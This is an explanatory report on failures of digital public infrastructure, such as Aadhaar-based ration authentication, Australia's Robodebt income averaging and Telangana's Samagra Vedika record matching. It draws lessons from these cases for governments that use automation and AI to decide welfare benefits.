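# Lessons from digital public infrastructure failures for deploying AI in government services

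## Digital public infrastructure, its failures and AI in benefit decisions

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means the shared national systems for proving identity, making payments and exchanging data that many public services now run on. The best-known example is Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which is the largest in the world. Over about two decades, governments have moved food rations, pensions and cash grants onto such systems. Some of those rollouts cut eligible people off from their benefits, leaked personal data, or led to uses that nobody had approved. AI now helps decide who receives many of the same benefits, often using the same records, so people who deploy or judge these AI systems can learn from those earlier mistakes.

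Digital public infrastructure (DPI) has no formal definition, as Mudliar (2026) observes in *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency*, though most accounts treat identity, payments and data exchange as its essential parts. The World Bank's *Digital Public Infrastructure and Development* describes an approach that creates "foundational, digital building blocks designed for the public benefit", and adds that such systems must embed principles like inclusion and privacy by design. Under a strict reading, a system that shut out the poor would not count as DPI, so a definition that covers whatever countries have actually built is more useful for studying failures. Fetter, Rao and Eaves (2025), in *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report*, looked at 210 countries and found DPI-like identity systems in at least 64, payment systems in 97 and data exchanges in 103. They caution that such counts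 rely on proxies like technical specifications and legal frameworks, which give a narrow picture of how a system works in practice.

### One household's grain

India's Public Distribution System supplies subsidised grain every month, and the National Food Security Act of 2013 guarantees it to about 75% of the rural population and half of the urban population. A household of farm labourers in rural Rajasthan, the state where Mudliar did fieldwork, might be among those entitled to it.

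The household first needs a ration card, which lists every family member. An office checks the family's income against a limit and links each member's Aadhaar number to the card, a step called seeding. The first hazard is delay. Delhi had more than 300,000 long-pending applications in July 2026, and officials were returning the forms for applicants to resubmit "fully completed", according to The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026).

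Next, the records have to match. This is the data-exchange part of DPI, and it fails over small differences between databases, such as the spelling of the father's name or a date of birth, often because of a data-entry error made years ago. The household has to get the records corrected, and it cannot draw its grain until they match. Mudliar describes people travelling between government offices, post offices and Aadhaar enrolment centres and being rejected along the way, without reliable information about which document would solve the problem.

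With a working card, one member of the household goes to the ration shop each month. The dealer connects a point-of-sale machine to the internet, enters the card number and selects the family member who will prove the household's identity. That person scans a finger, and if the print matches the one in the Aadhaar database, the dealer releases the grain. This check, called authentication, requires a working network, a responsive server and a readable fingerprint at the same time. If the network is down, people wait or come back another day, and day labourers lose wages. If the scanner rejects the finger three times, the person may have to wait several hours, sometimes up to a day, to try again. Manual work and age wear fingerprints down, so many farming families send a child, who misses school to go. Official data that Mudliar obtained through a right-to-information request showed that children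 from households below the poverty line were over-represented among those authenticating.

As a fallback, the system sends a one-time password to the phone number on the Aadhaar record. This helps families who keep that phone in credit and have it with them. If the main earner has taken the household's only phone to work, the fallback fails too, and the family gets no grain.

A cash grant follows the same path until the last step, where the payments part of DPI replaces the shop. India links a bank account, an Aadhaar number and a mobile phone, and pays directly into the account. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) counts 93 countries with real-time retail payment systems whose operators serve the public interest, so the means of paying this way are common. The payment avoids the dealer and the grain scales, but it still depends on the bank's record of the person matching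 the records other bodies hold.

Eligible households can also lose their benefits later, when the state cancels inactive ration cards. A household that has not collected grain for months may have moved away, become better off or given up on the scanner, and the transaction log doesn't show which. Delhi cancelled more than 35,000 cards in 2026 because nobody had drawn grain on them for over a year. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reported that holders nationwide would have three months to reactivate a card by verifying their eligibility through e-KYC, an electronic identity check. Because e-KYC relies on Aadhaar, a family that stopped collecting grain after authentication failed may have to authenticate to reactivate its card.

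### Kinds of failure, kinds of error

Most of the ration household's troubles are cases of exclusion, in which the system keeps an eligible person from a service. DPI also fails through breaches, in which personal data reach people who have no right to them, and through function creep, in which someone uses the system or its data for purposes beyond the approved one. United Nations University's *Safeguarding Digital Public Infrastructure* lists similar dangers (exclusion, surveillance and cyber threats) and describes a 2024 UN framework that divides them into 13 risks, with more than 300 recommendations.

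Aadhaar is the usual example of function creep. India launched it in 2009 as a voluntary identity for people seeking welfare. Trikanad (2026) recounts in *The Aadhaar Paradox* how, over the following years, the authorities tied SIM cards, bank accounts and tax numbers to it, until living without it became difficult. The Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar but limited its scope. Trikanad, a lawyer and critic of the system, considers those limits porous in practice.

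A breach or function creep can happen even when every benefit decision is correct. Those decisions can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful denial, or exclusion error, occurs when an eligible person is refused a benefit, loses it or cannot collect it. The Rajasthan family with the unreadable fingerprint was wrongfully denied in this sense, even though no official ruled against it. A wrongful payment, or inclusion error, occurs when someone receives a benefit they are not entitled to.

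Any eligibility check involves a trade-off between wrongful payments and wrongful denials. Suppose a programme has 100,000 recipients, of whom 2,000 are not entitled. A check that catches 90% of those 2,000 and wrongly stops 3% of the other recipients ends 1,800 wrongful payments but creates 2,940 wrongful denials. Its overall accuracy is still about 97%, which would look good in a tender document. If the check's error rates stay the same, the number of wrongful denials for each wrongful payment stopped rises as wrongful payments become rarer.

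The two errors also differ in who notices them. Auditors can find a wrongful payment in the government's accounts, but a wrongful denial costs the treasury nothing, and the household that goes without the benefit may not know it was entitled to it.

### Why governments built them

Governments had good reasons to digitise welfare, because officials and dealers could invent recipients, sell subsidised grain on the open market, or keep applicants waiting as long as they liked. Leakage, the part of a programme's spending that never reaches its intended recipients, was a long-standing complaint about Indian welfare, and Trikanad records that Aadhaar's promoters promised to remove the "ghost beneficiaries" behind some of it. They also promised an identity to people who had none. That promise mattered less than it sounded, because only about 0.01% of those who enrolled had no earlier document.

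Speed was another motive. Brazil's national social security institute, INSS, uses software to decide many pension and disability claims, and one aim was to shorten queues. An audit summarised in Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) found that this aim was only partly met.

Ghost beneficiaries did exist. When Delhi cancelled 179,825 ration cards covering 745,107 people, officials reported that 4,987 people were drawing grain on the cards of the dead and 29,391 on duplicates. But most of the people affected, more than 647,000, lost their cards because tax data showed someone in the household earning over 600,000 rupees a year, when the limit for the whole family had been 120,000. Fingerprint checks can expose ghosts and duplicates, but a government has to join its ration list to tax and payroll records to check incomes. India has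 begun to do this on a large scale. Hindustan Times' *PDS checks* (2026) reported that the country had flagged 262,000 of its own employees for possibly drawing subsidised grain they weren't entitled to.

### What AI does in a benefits office in 2026

An automated decision is one that software makes or, in practice, determines, whether the software applies fixed rules or a model that has learned from data. Much of what officials and newspapers call AI mixes the two. Such software does roughly six jobs.

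Record matching is the use of AI closest to older DPI work. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that in September 2026 Kerala began to scrutinise and reclassify priority ration cards held by households with an income-tax payer. The state used AI and civil supplies data to find these households. A reviewer should first ask the state whether a person confirms each match before a card changes category.

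Before approving food assistance, Michigan uses AI alongside fixed rules to flag cases that may be ineligible or fraudulent, for someone to check. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* quotes the state's assurance that an eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision.

Kenya has gone much further with assessment. Few people in its informal economy have income or tax records, so the Social Health Authority asks about things like a household's water source, toilet and possessions, and a machine-learning model predicts its income from 43 variables. The household then owes a percentage of that predicted income for health cover. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) argues that the poorest households fared worst. The authority replies, in People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after expose*, that everyone owes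 the same 2.75% of income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month, and that predicting means from living conditions is accepted practice worldwide. The flat rate does not answer the complaint, which is about the predicted income it applies to. The model is used to set a charge rather than a benefit, but access to public healthcare depends on that charge. South Africa used automated vetting to determine who was eligible for a cash grant. The High Court found the vetting unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

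Examples of AI used only to read documents are harder to find. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports the closest current case, in New Hampshire, where officials are working with Google's Gemini model to streamline how people submit information when they open an unemployment claim. This is the intake stage, before the claim is decided.

Nevada's unemployment agency has bought a Google system that drafts appeal rulings. After a hearing, the system goes through the evidence, looks up the relevant law and writes a ruling, which the referee who held the hearing must sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described the plan in 2026, shortly before the intended launch. The contract required 90% of the rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers, though the agency wanted a somewhat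 higher rate. In tests on old appeals, the system at times cited the wrong law or missed some of the documents. The agency's director says it has fixed both faults. A draft takes about five minutes and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, while a ruling without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The system may therefore save no time on a simple case unless the referee reviews the draft less carefully.

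Answering claimants is the automated job with the largest visible volume. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs a telephone chatbot that answers 74 common questions. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) found that automation of all kinds on the agency's national line handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month the year after. The chatbot doesn't decide benefits, and callers can ask for an employee during business hours. How well it serves them is less clear, because callers who deal only with the automated service never get the agency's post-call survey. Of the people who answered that survey, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact.

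Agencies announce these uses, but staff also use AI unofficially. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 95% of UK councils were using or exploring generative AI. They also learned from their own 17 interviews that council staff were pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, against national guidance. One interviewee said that well over a thousand people at one council used the site each month. An inventory of approved systems would miss this use and the possible breach.

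### How far the older record applies

The strongest reason to apply lessons from digital public infrastructure to AI is that AI systems use the same data. By July 2026, India had digitised 99.8% of its ration cards and linked 99.3% of beneficiaries to Aadhaar, yet a parliamentary finding put the number of cards with discrepancies at 29.1 million, as the Hindi-language newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026) reported. A model that uses those records as input also takes in the discrepancies. In Brazil, an internal audit by the social security agency, the INSS, examined 261 automatic refusals and found that 110 were based on answers in the online form that conflicted with the claimant's attachments or with the official register.

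The claimants are also largely the same. People with worn fingertips, a shared phone and three spellings of their name will have files that look anomalous to a model. The incentives are largely the same too. A US law will soon make states with high payment-error rates pay part of the cost of food assistance, but the main error rate doesn't count people who are wrongly denied. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch objects to using AI in this situation, where the state gains from an erroneous refusal.

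A caseworker who misunderstands the rules harms the people on one caseload, but software applies the mistake to everybody, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with its automated debt notices. In Brazil, INSS software analysed 2.2 million claims in 2023, 70% more than the year before, according to Anota Manaus. The country's comptroller, the CGU, linked a rise in the share of claims refused to the introduction of automatic analysis.

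Yet the Brazilian figures are also the best argument against treating this record as a case for human officials. Correio da Manhã (2025) reported that the federal audit court found faults in 10.94% of automatic refusals and 13.20% of manual ones. The comparison is rough because the manual refusals date from 2023 and the automatic ones from early 2024, software may well get the simpler claims, and the court found a further 28.64% with inconsistencies that could lead to a wrongful refusal. Still, the figures don't justify assuming that clerks were more accurate. A capable model that reads the attachments might have caught some of those 110 conflicts.

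The comparison is weakest on how errors are discovered. An auditor can test a fingerprint check by bringing a hundred known cardholders to the machine and counting the rejections, and researchers have run a full experiment on such checks in the ration shops of Jharkhand state. Kenya's income model is harder to test because nobody has a record of the true incomes it is meant to predict, so checking it would take a careful household survey. People also know at once when their fingerprint is rejected, and they can try another finger or complain to the dealer. Someone given a high risk score, or a predicted income twice their real one, may however see only a delay or a bill.

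Automated decisions were sometimes hard to explain even before agencies used learned models. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over the algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care, told Axios that for the first year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. He eventually worked it out alone. A patient outsider can work out a formula, but a large learned model may contain no comparable set of steps to find.

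## Deciding which decisions may be automated

An agency that wants to automate a benefit decision can begin by writing down the legal rule, the fact the rule depends on, and the data it will use to establish that fact. For an old-age pension, the rule might be that people qualify at 67, the fact would be the applicant's date of birth, and the data would be an entry in the civil register. The agency then asks whether the data prove the fact. A birth entry proves the applicant's date of birth if it is correct and belongs to the applicant.

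Accurate data can still fail to establish the fact a decision depends on. South Africa counted money arriving in applicants' bank accounts as income, though a deposit may be a loan or a gift. The Indian state of Telangana treated households as car owners because of vehicle records that belonged to other people. Kenya's health scheme has only a model's prediction of income.

### Rules and judgements

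Some decisions depend on an official's judgement because the law requires them to weigh something up. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for Australian agencies preparing new laws, separates these decisions from those that rest on objective criteria. Its examples of judgement include whether someone is a fit and proper person, whether they have made reasonable efforts, and whether a course of action is in the public interest. Age, a date of arrival and the number of children on a birth register are objective.

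Software can process a judgement only by replacing it with something countable. Suppose an agency decides that fewer than ten job applications a month means a person has not made reasonable efforts to find work. The program will then penalise someone who fell short because they spent three weeks in hospital, even though an official would have excused them. Lawyers call this use of a fixed rule "fettering a discretion", and the guidance lists it among the things Senate committees look for in bills that authorise automation.

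The wording of a law doesn't always show whether a decision is objective or requires judgement. Residence, for example, is objective if the statute defines it as a registered address, but it requires judgement if officials have to decide where a person's main home is, as they would for a child who divides the week between two parents. Many provisions pair a clear rule with an exception for "good reason" or hardship. Software can apply the rule, but it has to refer anyone who claims the exception to an official.

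In a drafting note, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel counts software that only recommends a decision, summarises a file or matches data as automated decision making. When the software makes the decision itself, legislation must expressly authorise this and name a person, usually a minister or the agency head, who is legally taken to have made the decision. The note is drafting advice and not a statement of official policy, but an agency elsewhere could adopt both conditions without waiting for a law.

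### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt, the scheme that Australia ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, went wrong because its income data did not match the periods used to calculate benefits. Australian income tests apply to each fortnight's earnings. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, and a person with irregular hours could be entitled to a different amount each time. The tax office's data gave a total for a longer period, which did not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

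According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a step known as income averaging, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software registered a possible overpayment.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the next 13 on benefits with no earnings.

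| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

The tax office's total and the person's reports are both correct, but averaging assigns A$13,000 of income to fortnights when the person earned nothing. The size of the debt depends on the income test. If, for illustration, the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$425 in each of those 13 fortnights, and the government would demand A$5,525 that the person did not owe.

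Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but many benefit claimants have casual or seasonal work. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the later public inquiry, adds in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it suits students particularly badly because the academic and tax years don't coincide. The method could also hide real overpayments. If the person in the example had drawn benefit during the 13 working fortnights and concealed the wages, averaging would have moved half of those wages into fortnights when the person was no longer claiming.

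A difference between someone's average income and the income they reported may be a fair reason to ask questions, but Robodebt treated it as proof of false reporting unless the claimant could refute it. The system sent a letter saying that the tax office's figures differed from the person's own and asking them to confirm or update their income by a set date. If no adequate reply came, it assumed that the earlier reports were false and issued a debt notice. An adequate reply required payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years before, which people often had great difficulty getting. Victoria Legal Aid describes this as a "reverse onus". Because silence counted against the claimant, a person who never saw the letter could end up in debt.

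The government then recovered the money from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors. In total, it unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### The legal advice

Officials had doubts about averaging income before the scheme began, according to the findings of the Royal Commission, a 2023 public inquiry, quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Human Services, the department that paid benefits, first raised the idea in late 2014. Lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for the policy, advised then that the law was based on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff also warned at the time that debts calculated by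 averaging might be wrong.

In February 2015 Human Services told the ministers concerned in a paper that Social Services thought the plan would need new legislation. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed the paper on 20 February and agreed that officials should develop the proposal. By 3 March the officials had a draft for Cabinet stating that no legislation was required. They did not mention averaging and falsely wrote that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

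The Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled", because he knew of the earlier advice and did not ask why it had been reversed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the findings against him. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, assigns much of the responsibility to the heads of the departments' legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts.

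More warnings followed once the scheme was running. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The Guardian later found another 76 cases in which tribunal members set robodebts aside, according to Pro Bono Australia, and the government appealed none of them. An appeal would have produced a published ruling at the tribunal's next level. Without one, the department could keep averaging everyone else's income after a claimant won. Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine* reports that a private law firm also advised Social Services in 2018 that debts raised by averaging were unlawful. The scheme continued until the following November.

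Australia's Robodebt scheme ended with a test case, Amato, on 27 November 2019. The government consented to a declaration that the demand for payment was invalid, because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that the debt was owed.

Under the 2021 court order, a debt for a benefit that depends on fortnightly income is invalid if the government assumed a higher income than the person had reported, calculated that income by averaging, and relied solely on tax data, with no evidence that the person's pay was steady. Debts that officials calculated from payslips and bank statements remained valid. Largely for this reason, about 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action received nothing from the settlement. Mismatches between reported income and tax data had therefore pointed to some real overpayments, and could have been used to flag cases if staff had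 then obtained evidence of actual fortnightly earnings.

### The inquiry and the repayments

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. In its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". It also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, when the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it.

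Several of the Commission's recommendations apply while an agency is still deciding whether to automate. A proposal to Cabinet should state whether it needs a change in the law, and officials should attach any legal advice on that point. They should also document the assumptions and data behind the savings they promise. Because a department can avoid an unwelcome legal opinion by never asking the lawyer to finish the draft, the Commission proposed giving departments three months to either obtain a final version or record why they did not want one. It also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

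The government began refunds before the inquiry, announcing in May 2020 that it would return everything it had collected on averaged debts. It also reduced the unpaid debts to zero. A settlement approved in June 2021 added A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. The judge who approved it saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

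The Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to reopen the settlement. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, which can amount to the civil wrong of misfeasance in public office. The parties settled in 2025, so no court tried the allegation. The judge who approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026 thought the allegation was stronger for the period from 2017 onward.

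The government will pay up to A$548.5 million under this second agreement, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who were wrongly charged but paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The agreement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a robodebt materially contributed to that death.

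The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered. That is less than a third of the number who received unlawful debts. The 2021 settlement did not require registration. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected dates for fixed payments. Individual payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

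Another law was needed to stop the compensation from reducing people's benefits. The Knox settlement law received royal assent on 18 September 2026. It excludes the payments from social security and veterans' income tests and from rules that let the government recover compensation, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Recipients must still report changes in their bank balances and assets.

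The New Daily puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes roughly A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected.

### What Australia proposed in 2026

The Commission had asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* records a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government named such a framework among its AI safety priorities, with the Attorney-General to lead the work. Three years after the Commission's report, the plan to develop rules for federal agencies had not yet produced a bill.

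Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would ban unlawful automation and, with exceptions, the automation of discretionary judgements. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating an action and explain the results to the people affected. Staff would need the power to override high-risk systems. The bill would create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, audit them. It would not authorise any automation, so an agency would still need another law that permits its system.

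The bill's ban on automating judgements would be a considerable change. Under current drafting guidance, an agency should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before using software to make such decisions, but parliament can still authorise it. The bill's practical effect would depend on its exceptions, and as a private member's bill it is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

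Under a separate duty that takes effect on 10 December 2026, organisations covered by federal privacy law will have to disclose in their privacy policies what personal information their programs use and what kinds of significant decisions those programs make. The Attorney-General's Department confirms that this includes government agencies. The duty would have helped a researcher discover that Robodebt existed, but a general notice could omit the most important detail, the averaging.

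Australia still runs automated compliance systems. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that some of the harshest automated welfare penalties were about to resume. The government had begun suspending these penalties more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

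### The case for automating

The audit of Brazil's benefit refusals showed that manual decisions are not necessarily safe. The AIIA, which represents Australia's technology industry, argues in its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025) that automation can make public services more efficient and accurate. It also acknowledges Robodebt as a warning about poor management.

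Software can award a pension the same day if the register already shows that the applicant has reached pension age and lives in the country. Waiting a month would add no evidence and would leave the applicant without income, which is hardest on people with no savings.

Fixed rules also treat similar cases the same way, while two clerks may read the same file differently. A bad rule repeats its error across many cases, but that consistency makes the damage easier to trace. The Australian government could identify the affected debts because they all came from one method, though this still took a large and expensive programme. Scattered mistakes by hundreds of clerks would have been harder to find.

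Automation can also reduce bribery. An official who controls a queue or decides eligibility can demand money for an earlier place or a favourable decision. When a program applies a published rule to a record instead, officials have fewer chances to do this. Some of the opportunity shifts to whoever enters the record or grants exceptions, so an agency that automates to prevent corruption should log those actions too.

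The advantages of automation are greatest where rules are objective and records are good. There is also a case for automating approvals before refusals. If software grants a pension when the evidence is clear and sends doubtful cases to staff, most applicants get a faster decision, and nobody is automatically refused because a record is incomplete.

### A test for officials

An official can put the following questions to a proposed system before anyone buys or builds it.

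1. Does the law allow software to make this decision? The answer should come from a lawyer in a final written opinion, and a named official should be responsible for the result.
2. What are the rule, the fact and the data? If the three lines don't fit on one page, the proposal probably contains several decisions that need separate answers.
3. Can staff think of an honest person for whom the data would give the wrong answer? They should work the case through by hand, as with the 13 fortnights of work above. If such people are common among claimants, the data may justify an enquiry but not a decision.
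4. Does any part of the rule call for judgement? That part goes to a person, along with any claim to an exception.
5. What happens if the claimant doesn't reply? If silence alone leads to a debt or a refusal, the agency has not proved its case.
6. Would a simple rule do the job?

A simple rule is better than a learned model whenever the law already specifies the calculation, as it does for working out a benefit from a fortnight's earnings. A model trained on past decisions can at best reproduce the correct result, and it may also reproduce past mistakes. A model trained on Robodebt's files would have learned that people with uneven earnings owe the government money. A claimant or a tribunal can also check a simple rule by hand. Robodebt's rule was wrong, but it was simple enough for tribunal members to see the error.

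Learned models are more useful for extracting evidence. A current language model can read payslips in a dozen formats and list the pay for each fortnight. The claimant can compare that list with the payslips, and a fixed rule can then calculate the benefit. If the model misreads a payslip, the claimant can point to the wrong figure and its date in the list.

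## Checking how records are matched to people

A payslip that a claimant hands over almost certainly belongs to that claimant, but an agency that finds a car in the transport department's register has to work out whose it is before counting it against anyone. Software usually does this by record matching, or entity resolution, which means deciding whether records in different databases belong to the same person. If the software matches a stranger's car to someone in a family, the family can lose its grain even when every later step works correctly.

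Matching is easy when both databases hold the same reliable identity number. Many don't, so the software compares names, addresses and dates of birth, which different offices record differently. The human rights organisation Amnesty International gives the example of a person listed as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one record and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another. A program that accepts only identical spellings misses this match, and allowing small differences in order to catch it may also link two people whose names are merely similar.

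### From raw records to one profile

The software begins by cleaning the data. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes how a program discards words like "lives" and "at" from a sentence about someone living in Durham, North Carolina, and sorts the rest into a house number, a road, a town and a state. Cleaning can also standardise abbreviations, so that "Mohd" and "Md" both become "Mohammed". This brings together records of the same person, but it can erase a small difference that distinguished two people.

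Comparing every record with every other one would take too long. Telangana, with more than 30 million residents, had over 380 million records, which makes about 72 quadrillion possible pairs. The software therefore sorts records into groups that share something, such as a first name or a date of birth, and compares only the records within each group. *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) calls this blocking. If a clerk mistyped a man's date of birth on one of his two records, the software may put them in different groups and never compare them.

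Each remaining pair gets a similarity score, which *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) puts on a scale from 0 to 1. The long-established Fellegi–Sunter method bases the score on how much more often a detail agrees when two records belong to the same person than when they don't. Suppose two records of the same person agree on the surname 95% of the time. If records of different people share that surname in one pair in a thousand, agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by 950. If they share it in one pair in twenty, agreement multiplies the odds by only 19. A program that uses one average figure for all surnames will overstate the evidence linking people with common surnames to other people's records.

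The agency, or more often its supplier, then chooses a threshold, and the software treats pairs that score above it as matches. Finally, the software clusters the matched pairs so that each person has one group of records. A simple method joins all connected records, so if record A matches B and B matches C, all three are treated as one person's, even when A and C look nothing alike. *Efficient and Effective ER with Progressive Blocking* (2020) acknowledges that the resulting clusters may be noisy. A caseworker sees only the combined profile, which governments like to call a "golden record", according to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists.

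### Two men on Station Road

Suppose Mohd Rafiq holds a ration card and lives at 12-4-86 Station Road. The electricity company lists him as Md Rafeeq, at 12-4-86 Stn Road. Another man, Mohd Rafi, lives at 12-4-68 Station Road and owns a car. The software compares the electricity and car records with the ration card, scores how closely the names and addresses match, and averages the two scores for each record. The scores below are invented.

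| Record compared with the ration card | Same man? | Name | Address | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity account, Md Rafeeq | Yes | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Car registration, Mohd Rafi | No | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the software links Rafiq's electricity account to his profile but not the other man's car. At 0.80, it links both, so Rafiq's profile wrongly shows a ration-card holder with a car. At 0.90, it links neither.

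A threshold works in this example because the true pair happens to score higher. If the electricity company had left out the house number, its record might have scored below the car's, and no threshold would have sorted them correctly. A date of birth or a father's name would help, but only some of the databases in Telangana have them. A current language model would recognise Md and Mohd as the same name and Rafeeq as a likely spelling of Rafiq, but it could not tell apart two neighbours who are both called Mohd Rafiq.

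A low threshold causes wrongful denials when a match takes a benefit away, as with the car here. A high threshold causes them when a person needs a match to qualify, for instance when the agency looks up applicants' ages in the birth register. An agency that sets a single threshold for both purposes is likely to harm people in one of them.

States also have a financial incentive to find more matches. Amnesty International argues that a state that has paid for such software has to show that it finds fraud. When Telangana presented its own system to the World Bank, it described the savings first and false accusations only much later.

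### Samagra Vedika

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and was using it in most welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). The system links up to 30 government databases. It appears to compare names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names, but outsiders don't know exactly how, because the state refused to release the code, saying the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it.

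A family in Telangana qualifies for a food security card if its income is below 150,000 rupees a year in rural areas or 200,000 in urban areas. It must also have no member who owns a four-wheeled vehicle, has a regular job or runs a business such as a shop. The system searches the databases for records showing that a family breaks any of these rules, and it marks the whole family as ineligible if it finds one close enough match.

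This makes matching errors a greater risk for large families. If errors were independent and the software wrongly attached a disqualifying record to one person in a hundred, it would affect about 3% of three-person households and nearly 8% of eight-person households. Checking more databases raises the risk in the same way. Telangana had about 10.5 million ration cards covering 34 million people in July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026), so an error on even 1% of cards would affect about 105,000 households.

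Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living in a Hyderabad slum, lost her card in 2016. She applied for a new one and waited more than four years before the state refused in 2021, saying her husband owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, had been a rickshaw puller. The system had wrongly matched him to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, Bee found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials accepted that the algorithm had made an error but then refused her again, saying her family's income was too high, which the Pulitzer Center reports was untrue.

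Another Hyderabad resident, Maher Bee, applied in 2018 and got the same answer three years later, though polio had left her husband unable to drive. She told reporters that she pays ten rupees a kilogram instead of three for subsidised rice from dealers who siphon it off. In November 2023 the High Court found her eligible, but she would have to wait until the state next issued cards.

From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The government at first said all of these claims were fraudulent.

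S Q Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations, but the state High Court dismissed his case. He appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 27 April 2022. The state's lawyer said that a "system check" had identified the bogus cards and that people whose cards had been cancelled could apply again. The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for 'en masse' cancellation* reported that one of the judges, B R Gavai, compared this to convicting a person and then holding the trial. The court heard that the state had used 17 criteria, and Deccan Herald adds that the state described the cancellations as part of a nationwide exercise.

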